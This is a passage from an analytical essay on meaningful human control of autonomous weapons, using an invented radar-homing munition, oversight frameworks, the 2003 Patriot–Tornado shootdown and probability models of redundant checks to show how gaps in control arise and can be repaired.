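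Roorda's account of the NATO process raises another problem for his argument. He distinguishes particular targets that staff have studied and validated from targets that merely belong to an approved set, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type. When forces find a target of the second kind, they must collect more data and get approval before attacking it, which is called dynamic targeting. A munition that chooses which radar to strike attacks a member of a set without anyone taking these steps, so its users are not following the process he describes. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly object that control at the planning stage helps little with such targets of opportunity. Roorda lists limiting dynamic targeting among his safeguards, but a munition that searches for targets is designed to attack ones nobody has found yet.

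### Whether one person is enough

It may seem absurd that one well-informed person could bring a whole weapon system under control. For example, a designer might understand the sensor thoroughly and expect to be blamed if something goes wrong, while none of the commanders who use the weapon understand it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require every action of the system to be traceable to a person who both understands the weapon and answers for it, so an assessor should look for such a person for each strike. It needn't always be the same person. Responsibility may trace back to an engineer if the munition explodes in its launcher, and to the commander if the munition hits a correctly identified radar in a crowded street. But many bad strikes result from a combination of facts. If the sensor confuses certain weather radars with military ones and there is a weather station in the search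 area, somebody must know both facts to foresee the strike.

The words "in a position to understand" make the condition easier to meet. A commander who had a clear test report but didn't read it was arguably in a position to understand. That may be enough to make blame fair, but it won't prevent the strike. If the aim is prevention, the assessor should ask what the commander actually understands.

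Some later versions loosen the condition further. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, write that the same "(group of) persons" must appreciate the system's limits and their own responsibility for it. Their example is a partly automated car whose maker knows its limits but shifts responsibility to a driver who overestimates it. They count this as a failure of tracing, so a group can't qualify merely because different members meet each requirement, or the maker and driver would qualify together.

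The same difficulty arises in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which covers crisis-management technologies and lets "a responsible human or institution" hold the understanding. Armies do keep knowledge in files that outlast any officer, but if an institution counts, the programmers and commanders in the original case would pass the test as soon as one defence ministry employed them all. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of automated driving, summarises the tracing condition as the possibility of tracing responsibility to at least one human. The summary doesn't mention understanding, and a condition worded that way gives an assessor little to check.

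*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) still requires at least one human who understands the system and is in an appropriate position to bear moral responsibility for it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) does too, and lists situations with several people as a challenge for tracing, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did seven years earlier. Requiring at least one such person is still the better test for a weapon, because an institution can have a report that nobody has read, and only a person can read it and call off an attack.

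### Whether that person needs power

The formal condition requires only understanding. A tester could know how the sensor fails, know that the army will use the munition near towns, and expect people to blame her if it goes wrong. If she withheld a pass and a superior overruled her, she would still meet both parts of the condition, but she couldn't prevent anything, and blaming her would be unfair.

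*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about AI systems that write software, applies a 2023 principle that fits the overruled tester's case: responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control the outcome. If someone is held responsible for an action they lacked the authority, information, tools or time to halt, responsibility "has followed proximity rather than control". One suggested remedy is to move responsibility to whoever already has the controls. In the tester's case, that would be the superior who accepted the risk, provided the superior understood it.

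Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also seem to require that the person have the power to affect the outcome. They write that tracing is more than a way of finding someone to blame because it requires individuals who are "capable and motivated" to take active steps against unwanted outcomes. So the test should include capability. The person needn't be able to stop the weapon in flight, since the drunk driver also had no real control at the moment of the crash. But there must have been a time when the person both understood the weapon and could still have changed what happened.

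Motivation can't be part of the tracing condition, because that would contradict another of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples. In it, a commander uses a weapon she knows can't comply with the law of armed conflict to carry out an unlawful attack for military advantage. They say that tracing is satisfied and that she is clearly culpable. Yet she has no wish to prevent unwanted harm, unless "unwanted" just means unwanted by her. It would be more consistent to say that understanding and power make blame fair, and that motivation makes someone more likely to use that power well.

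### When the designer and the commander want different things

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracking is satisfied in the same example, because the weapon responds to what the commander wants. They accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad ends. Their sense of the phrase is narrower than the usual political one, in which control is supposed to keep the use of weapons lawful. Whether a weapon satisfies tracking also depends on whose reasons count. The condition requires only human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, which could be a designer's or a legislator's rather than the operator's. Choosing among them is a moral judgement.

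Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds the word "reason" ambiguous here. A motivating reason is the reason somebody acts on, and on a common view it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one.

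He argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. A drug addict has strong motives for taking the drug and acts on them, but lacks the ability to respond to the good reasons for stopping. If tracking is appealing because it draws on the theory of guidance control, it can't mean obedience to whatever somebody happens to want.

On his reading, the unlawful attack would probably fail the tracking condition. Civilians at the target are a reason against attacking whether or not the commander cares about them, and her weapon couldn't respond to their presence. His reading also changes how to assess a disagreement between designer and commander, because the assessor should ask which of them is right about the facts and the law, and whether the system would respond to those. These are the right questions, but they don't settle what an engineer should build when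 the answers are unclear.

Veluwenkamp also doubts that tracking can identify who is responsible. Classical utilitarians, for example, think that all moral reasons are the same for everyone. If saving a life is a reason for the operator, it is equally a reason for the designer, so learning that the weapon responded to this reason doesn't single out either of them. He describes three ways to escape the problem:

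- Deny that all reasons are shared like this, which means rejecting many moral theories.
- Go back to motivating reasons, and lose the support of the theories of responsibility on which the account relies.
- Let tracing alone settle who is responsible, and use tracking only to ask whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts.

He prefers the last of these. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept it with little change to their account, since their verdict on the programmers and commanders already depends on tracing. But it makes the loosened versions of tracing more worrying, because tracing would then be the only way to identify the responsible person.

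Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had earlier tried to order the competing reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. For example, a driver steers right to leave the motorway, leaves the motorway to get home, and goes home to sleep well before work. The intention to steer is proximal, the later aims are more distal, and laws and social norms are more distal still. A system can respond to proximal reasons without responding to more distal ones. A car may brake whenever its driver presses the pedal, yet have no way to detect that an inattentive driver is about to crash.

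Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate one possible rule for conflicts between reasons. The system discards any reason that conflicts with a more distal one, then follows the most proximal of those left. In their example, John drives past a crash and wants to go home, but his car overrides the accelerator and pulls over because the legal duty to help is more distal than his plan. They don't insist on this rule, and say that other policies might give users more freedom.

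The rule that more distal intentions override more proximal ones would be dangerous for weapons if an engineer applied it carelessly. Suppose the operator of the radar munition orders it to break off because a convoy of refugees has appeared. That order is more proximal than the plan to open a path for aircraft, so the munition should apparently ignore it. If the law forbids the attack, the order stands, because the law is more distal than the plan. But the law prevails because it binds everyone, not because it is more distal. The munition also cannot tell whether an attack is lawful, so the designers would do better to make it obey every order to break off. Leaving the radar standing may endanger the army's own aircrew, but refusing the order could kill the refugees.

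### The test applied to the radar munition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present both conditions as necessary, so a weapon that fails to meet either one is not under meaningful human control. They don't claim that meeting both is enough. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio prefer to treat the conditions as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees, and other researchers have developed ways to score them. For a decision about one weapon, a sensible first question is whether anyone meets the conditions at all.

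Suppose an assessor interviews the six contributors about a planned mission. The search area contains a weather station whose radar resembles a military one. The inventory already shows what each contributor can stop, so the assessor asks only what they understand and what they expect to answer for. Their replies are invented for this example.

| Contributor | Understands the munition and its possible effects | Expects to answer for the strike |
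|---|---|---|
| Requirement writer | No; nobody had designed the sensor yet | No |
| Design and data team | Knows that the sensor confuses such weather radars with military ones, but not that there is one in the area | No; assumes that the commander will |
| Tester | Knows the failures seen in trials, but not the area | For the test report only |
| Legal reviewer | Knows the summary of the test report, but not the area | For the legal advice only |
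| Planning commander | Knows about the weather station, but believes that the munition attacks only military radars | Yes |
| Launching operator | Knows how to launch it and order it to break off | For carrying out orders correctly |

Nobody meets the tracing condition. The design team and the commander have each done competent work, but they are in the same position as the programmers and commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's case.

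The obvious fix is to tell the commander about the weather radars, since the commander already knows the area and can change the plan. The army could instead post an engineer to headquarters, but it would also have to show the engineer every plan, give them authority to refuse, and make it clear that they will share the blame.

A signature on a form accepting responsibility would not be enough. *Meaningful human command* (2023) suggests approaching human control through command, and proposes advance control directives to make moral and legal responsibility possible. A directive issued before the fighting could be good evidence that a commander accepts responsibility. To test understanding, the assessor should ask the commander what the munition will do if the weather station is transmitting, if the crew park the radar beside a clinic, or if the enemy jams the link ten minutes after launch.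 The commander fails the test by answering that the munition will recognise the clinic or return to base.

Suppose the commander now correctly answers that the munition would dive at the weather station, can't detect a clinic, and without the link would keep searching for the rest of its two hours. Tracing is then satisfied for strikes that result from these limits, but tracking still isn't if the mission goes ahead as planned. The munition would attack the weather radar as readily as a military one, and a clinic's presence would change nothing unless somebody noticed it and the operator could still get an order through.

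A commander who knows this can move the search area away from the weather station and into empty desert, where the munition is unlikely to encounter situations it would handle wrongly. Separate lanes similarly keep cyclists away from a car that can't deal with them. If the enemy radars are in a town, no such area exists, and a commander who understands the munition well has a reason not to launch it.

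## Finding the gaps between contributions

A commander who knows that the radar munition works badly in towns can refuse to send it there, but someone has to discover the problem first. If the testers flew it only over desert, the commander has no report on towns, and everyone in the chain may reasonably think that someone else has dealt with the question. An assessor who interviews the contributors one by one may hear only about competent work, and has to compare their accounts to notice what is missing.

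A gap is something that control requires but no contributor supplies, often because each assumes another does. A tester who misreads an instrument has made a mistake rather than left a gap, because the tester was doing the job, though badly, and a second tester might notice the error.

### Five kinds of gap

A knowledge gap exists when someone has found a limitation of the weapon but the person who needs to know about it never finds out. Suppose a tester notices that metal roofs reflect the munition's radar pulses and draw it off course. She records this in an annex, but the planner receives only a one-page summary without the annex.

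In an ownership gap, each party thinks another is responsible for a task. For example, the manufacturer sends new software and leaves the army to decide whether to repeat the trials, while the army assumes the manufacturer would have asked for new trials if the software needed them.

An authority gap occurs when a person sees the fault but can't stop the weapon. For example, an analyst watching pictures from a separate drone sees a bus pull up beside the radar. Only the launching operator can order the munition to break off, and the analyst has to go through two headquarters to reach them.

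A timing gap arises when someone makes a check before the facts it concerns exist. If the planner counts the civilians in the search area at dawn for a launch at noon, even a careful count will miss the people who come when a market opens there at ten.

A change gap occurs when somebody alters the software after approval, or when the army uses the weapon in surroundings the approval didn't cover. The certificate still looks valid, so nobody has a reason to review the weapon again.

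Several kinds of gap can combine in one strike. Moving the munition from desert to town creates a change gap, which is most harmful if the commander also doesn't know where the trials took place. The gaps are still worth separating because they need different fixes. Better reports won't help the analyst who can already see the bus, and giving the planner more authority won't update the dawn count.

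### The Comprehensive Human Oversight framework

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum designed the Comprehensive Human Oversight framework for autonomous weapons as a grid of three layers and three phases. The technical layer covers the machine, the socio-technical layer covers the people who work with it, and the governance layer covers the institutions that supervise them. The phases are before, during and after the weapon's deployment. Someone using the framework lists what provides control in each of the nine cells, looks for empty cells, and then checks the links between cells, because what happens in one often depends on information from another.

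The three researchers filled in the grid for the Netherlands.

| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process | Evaluation for parliament, sometimes with a second review after five years |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement, command relationships, area of responsibility | Forward air controller, who can exercise different levels of control over a weapon's release | After-action report, which goes through the military police to the public prosecutor |
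| Technical | Weapon control status, a setting that fixes how tightly people control the weapon | Guidance feedback in some missiles; none in most weapons after launch | Battle damage assessment |

They identified two gaps in the control of autonomous weapons, both during deployment. In the governance layer, no independent institution oversees what the weapon does. The Dutch targeting process is the existing control there, but the armed forces run it themselves, and a military court can review a case only afterwards. In the socio-technical layer, nobody continuously controls the particular actions a fully autonomous weapon takes to reach its goal.

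The framework concentrates on accountability, meaning that a person must explain their conduct to a body that can question them, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. The explanation can fail in each layer. The weapon may keep no usable record of why it attacked, the operator may lack the training to interpret the record, or there may be no institution that asks the operator to explain the attack. An assessor of the radar munition could check for the first failure fairly quickly by finding out whether the munition transmits the matched signal before it dives, since the warhead will destroy anything stored on board.

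The missing independent oversight is the more informative of the two gaps. The other exists almost by definition, because a fully autonomous weapon chooses its own actions and so leaves a blank wherever the grid lists human control over each action. That blank doesn't prove that such control is necessary, and the researchers leave open whether the remedy belongs in the technical, socio-technical or governance layer.

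Checking the links showed that lessons from the Dutch review after a mission often don't reach the next mandate, perhaps because a national government conducts the review while the UN or NATO writes the mandate. The cells alone would have hidden this gap, since both are full.

None of the Dutch instruments is a technical trial or a legal review of the weapon, so the grid would not show that the radar munition's trials were confined to the desert. It also doesn't distinguish good controls from bad ones, since an army with bad rules of engagement fills the same cell as an army with good ones. The grid is most useful for prompting an assessor to add people to the inventory, especially those who act after the strike, but the assessor needs other methods to test whether their contributions are any good.

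### Methods developed on cars

Most of the other detailed methods come from research on automated driving at Delft University of Technology. In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) examined three crashes of partly automated cars. In one, in Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car detected a pedestrian six seconds before hitting and killing her. Its software determined 1.3 seconds before the collision that the car had to brake. But the developers had disabled emergency braking and had not designed the system to alert the driver, who was distracted and reacted too late.

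Calvert and colleagues found the gap by asking whether a driver could actually do the job of watching the car and stepping in. A chart of who does what would have shown no gap, since the car drove and the driver was assigned to supervise it. Calvert and colleagues cite evidence that people who only monitor a machine lose track of the situation and react slowly, and that instructions in the manual to stay alert don't prevent this. The designers knew the car's limits, but they infer from the manufacturers' disclaimers that designers felt only limited accountability for its behaviour. That inference is weaker, because a company's disclaimer is poor evidence of what its engineers think.

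Likewise, the entry "the operator monitors the munition" in a list of who controls a weapon doesn't specify what the operator can see, how long a person can keep watching, or what they could do about a problem.

Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, tried to put numbers on such judgements. Their evaluation cascade scores the tracing condition, which requires a person who both understands the system and their own answerability for it. It covers four aspects:

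- A: whether there is operational control of the vehicle
- B: whether and how a human is involved
- C: how well that person understands the system and can use it
- D: how well that person understands their moral responsibility for it

Every potential controller gets a mark on a six-point scale, with 5 as the top. The highest mark on each aspect counts, on the reasoning that one fully capable person may be enough. The marks then cascade, so that the running score can never rise above that of an earlier aspect. The result is the lowest of the four highest marks:

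cascade score = min(max A, max B, max C, max D)

In a trial on a car that either a human or a computer could drive, the four aspects scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, so the car scored 2 overall. The result usefully draws attention to what people understand, because a high score for operational control can't make up for a low score for understanding.

But the arithmetic contains a trap. The highest mark for understanding the system and the highest mark for understanding one's responsibility may belong to different people. Take the designer and the commander of the radar munition, with invented marks:

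| | C: understands the munition | D: understands own responsibility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Commander | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Highest in the column | 5 | 5 | 1 |

If A and B also score 5, the cascade gives the munition full marks, even though the tracing condition rules out this arrangement. The assessor should reverse the order on these two aspects, taking each person's lower mark first and then the highest of those, which gives 1. The reversed calculation can never give a higher result than the original, so on this point the cascade can err only by scoring too high.

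Aspect A is also hard to apply to weapons. If only humans can score on it, an autonomous weapon scores almost zero once it has been in the air for a minute, regardless of what its commander understands. If the machine's own steering counts, as it seems to have done in the car trial, the score doesn't measure anything about people. A better test would be whether each contributor could change the outcome at a time when they understood it.

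The latest framework from this line of work, Calvert's (2025) *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, is broader and draws on research into weapons, cars and healthcare. It groups people by their distance from the machine. The user and any remote supervisor are close, designers, manufacturers and trainers are further away, and government, regulators and society are furthest. An analyst first identifies these groups, then asks how each could influence the machine, who understands enough to do so, and whose reasons the machine should respond to. To adapt the framework to a particular field, the analyst adds that field's laws and risks, decides where people must be able to intervene, and checks the result with the people who work there.

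Calvert adds to gap-finding mainly by following what happens after the machine enters service. Designers send software updates and trainers run new courses, which he calls explicit distal updating. Users learn from experience, and some machines adjust themselves, which he calls implicit proximal updating. He presents both mostly as ways to improve control, but with a weapon, either can also lead to a loss of control. A new signal library may help the weapon recognise more enemy radars while making the old test report worthless. If the software adjusts itself in service, there may be no point at which anybody decides that it has changed.

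Calvert's worked example, a sketch without data, comes from healthcare. Doctors review a diagnosis suggested by software before deciding on treatment, and the software alerts them when its confidence is low. A doctor usually has time to order another test, but the radar munition's operator cannot check the target again once the munition has begun its final dive.

### What does not carry over to weapons

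Some findings about cars should hold for weapons too. Operators of weapons are also human, and will also find it hard to stare at a quiet screen for two hours. Other parts of the car methods rest on conditions that war removes:

- The driver can usually see the road. The munition's operator has a position on a map and no view of the target.
- Cars provide a great deal of experience. The study of the three crashes cites estimates of many hundreds of millions of miles driven with partial automation and about one accident every 42,000 miles. An army may launch a few dozen munitions of one type in a war, and may never learn what some of them hit.
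- Other road users aren't trying to deceive the car. Enemy crews switch their radars off, imitate civilian signals and jam the link.
- A car that stops has usually made things safer. A munition that breaks off spares whoever is near the target, but perhaps leaves a working radar for the army's own pilots to fly into.

Even for cars, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* describes a lack of methods that directly evaluate whether the interaction between driver and car supports such control. The paper combines measurements of behaviour with questionnaires and interviews. An army could copy this approach in training, but the paper considers only the driver.

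Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) offers a framework built for weapons, which divides control into awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. Under awareness, it lists ways in which the controller's knowledge can fail, such as poor training, not understanding how the system makes decisions, and overestimating what it can do. These make good interview questions. Calvert objects that the framework centres on the operator and leaves out other people who influence the weapon. The objection is a little strong, since Kwik also expects the commander to understand the weapon, but a framework centred on the weapon's users doesn't help explain why the tester's annex never reached them.

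### A procedure for one weapon

The radar munition was tested in the desert, where it picked the right source in 196 of 200 runs (invented figures). A year later, the enemy has moved its radars into a town, and the army wants to use the munition there. Buildings reflect radar pulses, and the town has civilian transmitters that the trial range didn't have.

The assessor begins with a table that has a column for each contributor in the inventory and a row for each thing that control over this mission requires. Each cell records what the contributor supplies to meet that requirement, or whom they rely on for it.

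| Control requires that someone | Requirement writer | Design team | Tester | Legal reviewer | Planning commander | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| knows how the receiver behaves among buildings | Asked for use "in all terrain" | Relies on the trials | Tested in desert only | Read a summary that didn't name the site | Relies on the approval | Relies on the commander |
| knows which civilian transmitters are in the town | No | No | No | No | Has a map of military radars only | No |
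| weighs the expected civilian harm of this attack | No | No | No | Reviewed the munition in general | Does so, using the desert error rate | No |
| notices that conditions differ from those of the approval | No | Not told of the mission | Not told of the mission | Not told of the mission | Never saw the conditions | Never saw the conditions |
| can stop the search if something changes | No | Built the break-off command | No | No | Through the operator | While the link works, until the final dive |

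The assessor then reads across each row. Nobody supplies what the first, second and fourth rows require. In the third, the commander weighs the civilian harm, but the calculation uses an error rate of 4 in 200 that nobody has measured in a town, so this contribution depends on the empty first row. It helps to check which other cells each filled cell relies on.

The assessor next examines the handovers, the points at which one person's work becomes the basis for another's. At each handover, the assessor asks both sides what they assumed, who was told, and who could refuse to go on. Both sides need to be interviewed because their accounts may conflict. The tester may say everyone knew the trials were in the desert, while the reviewer says nobody mentioned a restriction.

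In this case the tester assumed that someone would compare the trial site with each mission, and told only the project office. The legal reviewer assumed that the trials matched the requirement, which said "all terrain", and could have refused approval but saw no reason to. The commander assumed that an approved munition could be used on any lawful mission. Each assumption was understandable given the document each person had received. The weak point is the handover from tester to reviewer, where a summary left out the name of the site.

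The contract is also a handover, and it is easy to forget because it comes years before any strike. The army may have bought the munition without the trial recordings, a right to be told about software changes, or access to the engineers after delivery. In that case, a planner who asks the right question can't get an answer. The assessor should read the contract itself, since officers may believe they are entitled to information the manufacturer never promised.

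The assessor then imagines a wrongful strike and works backwards. In this example, the munition has flown into a block of flats because a wall reflected the pulses of a real radar. The receiver mistook the reflection for the source because the trial range had no walls, so nobody had trained it to tell the two apart. The operator didn't stop the strike because the only information on the screen was a status message saying that the munition had found a target, which looked like success. The assessor needs to ask both why the error happened and why nobody stopped it, because the people who could have prevented it are often not the people who could have interrupted it.

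An imagined strike reveals only the gaps that arise in that strike, so the assessor needs to imagine several different ones. One might involve jamming, another a software update the night before, and another a ceasefire announced during the search for a target. People who have worked on the weapon tend to imagine failures they have already fixed, so it helps to have an outsider, or someone who has played the enemy in a war game, invent some of the strikes.

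The last part is an exercise with the real staff, using their own forms, radios and shift times. The assessor gives one person a new fact and tracks how it spreads. For example, the tester receives a new result showing that metal roofs confuse the receiver, and an hour later headquarters orders a launch over the town. If the warning takes 50 minutes to reach the operator during a two-hour search (invented figures), the army has found a delay that its organisation chart doesn't show. Staff who know they are in an exercise will probably be more alert than usual, so a lost warning is strong evidence of a gap, but a warning that arrives is weaker evidence that there is none.

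### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Patriot is an air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war.

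Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile heading for the battery. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. Because the crew chose to launch, Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon in this engagement. But the crew could do little to check the computer's identification, so the case shows how much can go wrong before a human decides to fire.

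The inquiry identified several contributing factors. The handovers and kinds of gap in this table are an interpretation of its findings. They concern control and are not meant to assign blame.

| Contributing factor | Handover at which someone could have caught it | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world instead of the known Iraqi threat | From the people who set the criteria to the force preparing for Iraq | Change |
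| The rules of engagement did not adequately protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified | From the people who knew the software's errors to those who wrote the rules | Knowledge |
| Training covered generic threats and fast reactions, with little on false alarms | From the trainers to the battery's commander | Knowledge |
| The battery was working without its own communications equipment, which was still in transit, and so had a poor picture of the airspace | From the supply staff to whoever accepted the battery as ready | Ownership |
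| The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the electronic queries | From battalion headquarters to the battery | Ownership |
| The Tornado's equipment for answering the queries had probably failed | From the ground crew to the aircrew, and from the aircrew to air traffic controllers | Timing |

The Tornado's failed equipment is a timing problem because even a careful check on the ground can't reveal a fault that develops in the air. The right time to check was in flight, before the aircraft came within range of friendly missiles.

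The Defense Science Board's task force reported that the system of electronic queries had performed poorly in training exercises before the war. People had known about the weakness for years, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. An exercise can reveal a gap, but someone must then be responsible for fixing it and have the money to do so.

The task force also judged that Patriot's way of operating was poorly suited to the war. Its procedures were largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software, which makes sense under a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Nearly everything in the sky was friendly, unlike in the conditions Patriot was designed for.

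An assessor might have found these gaps beforehand by imagining, in February 2003, that a Patriot had shot down a friendly aircraft, and then working backwards. The assessor could have started by asking how a battery tells that an aircraft is friendly. The answers would have included the electronic reply, the agreed flight routes, and the wider picture from headquarters. The next question could have been what remained if the reply failed at a battery without its communications equipment. Little remained except the crew's own judgement. The inquiry thought that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed, but their training had prepared them to fire early.

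Finding the gap is easier in hindsight. Before the war, an assessor doing the same search would have found a long list of possible gaps, most of them harmless, and would have had to decide which to pursue. The relevant handovers also crossed a national border. British technicians maintained the Tornado's equipment and American soldiers relied on its replies, so neither country's assessor would have seen the whole chain without the other's help.

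### Repairs and their costs

A simple first repair is to send a sheet of written assumptions with the weapon. For the radar munition, it would list the trial site, the software version, the signals known to confuse the receiver and an engineer to call. It should be short enough to read while planning a mission, and the planner should have to compare it with the search area before continuing. The testers would spend some days writing it, and the army would lose missions that it would otherwise have flown. Secrecy is a more serious problem. A list of everything that fools the munition would be very useful to the enemy, so the army will want to restrict it, perhaps so tightly that planners can't see it. Telling planners only "do not use among buildings" would protect the secret and still stop the town mission, but a planner who doesn't know the reason may be quicker to ignore the rule.

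Fresh approval after a change takes more time. The enemy alters its radar signals during a war, and a library that waits three months for trials may be out of date by the time it is approved. An army facing such delays will be tempted to call every update minor. It can reduce the delay by deciding beforehand which changes need which checks. When the library gains new entries, the engineers might have to run the receiver against a fixed set of recorded civilian signals, which could take a day. Moving the munition from desert to town would require new trials, because no existing recording shows how it behaves in a town. The army should write these rules before the war, when nobody has a particular mission to defend.

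Authority to refuse closes a different gap. The analyst who sees the bus could have a direct line to the operator and permission to order a break-off. The tester could have the power to bar the munition's use in conditions she hasn't tested. Some refusals will be wrong, and the army's own aircrew may die because a radar survived. A person who expects blame for bad strikes but never for missed ones will also refuse too often, and commanders will learn to bypass them. Allowing a superior to overrule a refusal reduces this problem, provided that the superior must first hear the reason and sign the decision, so that the knowledge at least reaches someone with the power to act on it.

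An independent body could also monitor operations as they happen, which would fill the empty governance cell that Verdiesen and her colleagues found. It would need cleared staff, access to live communications and the authority to interrupt a commander. Few armed forces would welcome this. If a munition searches for two hours, the body might only have time to record what happened. Such monitoring seems more promising for long campaigns, in which the body could stop later strikes after seeing what went wrong in earlier ones.

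Reports from users back to designers are the slowest repair to take effect, since they can prevent only later strikes. They are also easy to get wrong. The radar munition has no camera, so its operator may record a hit whenever the signal disappears, even though a reflection from a block of flats would disappear too. Checking the hit requires independent evidence from the ground or the air, and collecting it takes aircraft and analysts away from other work. If after-action reports go to a prosecutor, as they do in the Netherlands, crews may also describe their doubts and near misses less freely. A separate, confidential channel for technical faults would help the engineers, but it could hide evidence that investigators need, so the army would have to limit what it keeps confidential.

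The army can secure these repairs most cheaply before it signs the contract, while the manufacturer still wants the sale. It can ask for the trial recordings, notice of every software change, engineers who answer questions during operations, and a duty to investigate reported faults. These terms will raise the price, and some manufacturers will resist handing over data that competitors would like to see. If the army leaves the terms out, its planners may later have no legal way to get the engineers' data, even if the planners are careful and the engineers are willing to help.

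## Estimating what the controls prevent together

An army that has repaired every gap it can find still needs to estimate how many wrongful attacks its controls would stop. A wrongful attack is one the army should not make, for example because the target is civilian or because the strike would kill too many people nearby. The estimate covers only prevention, not legal judgement or responsibility. Even with that limit, the same list of contributors can lead to opposite answers, depending on how their work combines. All the figures for weapons in this section are invented.

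### Four checkers, two answers

Suppose a tester, a legal reviewer, the planning commander and the operator each have a chance to stop a wrongful attack by the radar munition. Each catches 60% of such attacks and misses 40%. If their mistakes are independent, so that a miss by one person makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all four miss is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0256

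or about 2.6%. Four mediocre checkers would together stop more than 97% of wrongful attacks. A defender of distributed control could hardly ask for a better result, but it depends entirely on independence.

Now suppose that all four work from the same map, which omits some civilian transmitters, and that in 20% of wrongful attacks this omission defeats everyone at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which several checks fail together because they rest on the same false assumption. Each person still catches 60% overall, so each must miss 25% of the remaining cases (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4). The chance that all four miss is then

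0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.203

or about 20.3%, nearly eight times as high. The four people's individual records would look the same in both cases.

Four more checkers using the same map would lower the figure only to 20.0%, while one more checker who also catches 60% but works from her own sources would lower it to 8.1%.

Checkers can also fail together without sharing a document, because some wrongful attacks are hard for anyone to recognise. Suppose half are easy to recognise and half are hard, and each checker catches 95% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. Even if the checkers' mistakes are independent within each half, all four will miss about 16% of wrongful attacks, almost all of them hard cases. An assessor who multiplies average miss rates will therefore usually underestimate how many wrongful attacks get past every checker.

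### Chains in which every step must work

Other controls form a chain in which every step must succeed. Suppose a bus pulls up beside the radar while the munition is searching. An analyst has to notice the bus, a duty officer has to pass on the warning, the operator has to understand it and send the order to break off, and the munition has to receive the order. If each of these five steps works 90% of the time, the chain works only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Adding a sixth step, such as relaying the message through another headquarters, would reduce this to 53%.

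By contrast, if five people who each catch only 60% of wrongful attacks could independently order the munition to break off, they would stop 99% of them. Both arrangements have five parts, but the one with the less reliable parts does far better. To tell them apart, the assessor can ask whether anyone else could still stop the attack if a particular person failed. If not, that person is a link in a chain rather than one check among several.

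These calculations leave out the lawful attacks that checkers stop by mistake. A checker who refused every strike would stop every wrongful one, but also every lawful one. Four independent checkers who each mistakenly refuse 10% of lawful strikes would together block 34% of them, and a commander who keeps losing missions this way will look for ways around the checkers.

### Sagan's argument about guards

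After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the facilities less secure. Redundancy means having several components that can each do the same job, so that the system survives if one fails. He described three ways redundancy can backfire.

Adding a component can create a new way for the whole system to fail. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains this with Sagan's example of an aircraft with extra engines. More engines make it less likely that all of them stop, but more likely that one catches fire and destroys the aircraft. Suppose each engine stops on 1 flight in 100 and catches fire on 1 in 10,000. A second engine reduces the expected losses from about 101 to 3 in every 10,000 flights, but having four engines raises them to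 4. Similarly, adding guards makes it more likely that one of them will help the attackers. An extra approval for a weapon may do harm less noticeably, for example by delaying the launch until the planner's count of nearby civilians is out of date.

People may also make less effort when they know that others are doing the same job, which Sagan calls social shirking. A legal adviser working alone might catch 70% of wrongful attacks. If the army adds a second adviser and each then makes less effort and catches only 40%, together they catch 64% (1 − 0.6²), less than one adviser working alone.

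Finally, people may take more risks when a system is safer, which is called overcompensation. Suppose that without checks, 5 of every 100 desert missions would end in a wrongful attack, and that the checks miss 20% of these, so one still happens. The army improves the checks until they miss only 10%, and then feels confident enough to use the munition in towns, where 25 of every 100 missions would end in a wrongful attack without checks. Wrongful attacks rise from 1 to an average of 2.5 per 100 missions, even though the checks are better.

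Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives NASA's Genesis spacecraft as a likely case of shirking. It crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers contributed to the failure, but this is only a guess. If the reviewers all trusted the same incorrect drawings, the crash could instead have been a common-cause failure. The difference matters because using fewer reviewers might stop shirking but wouldn't correct the drawings.

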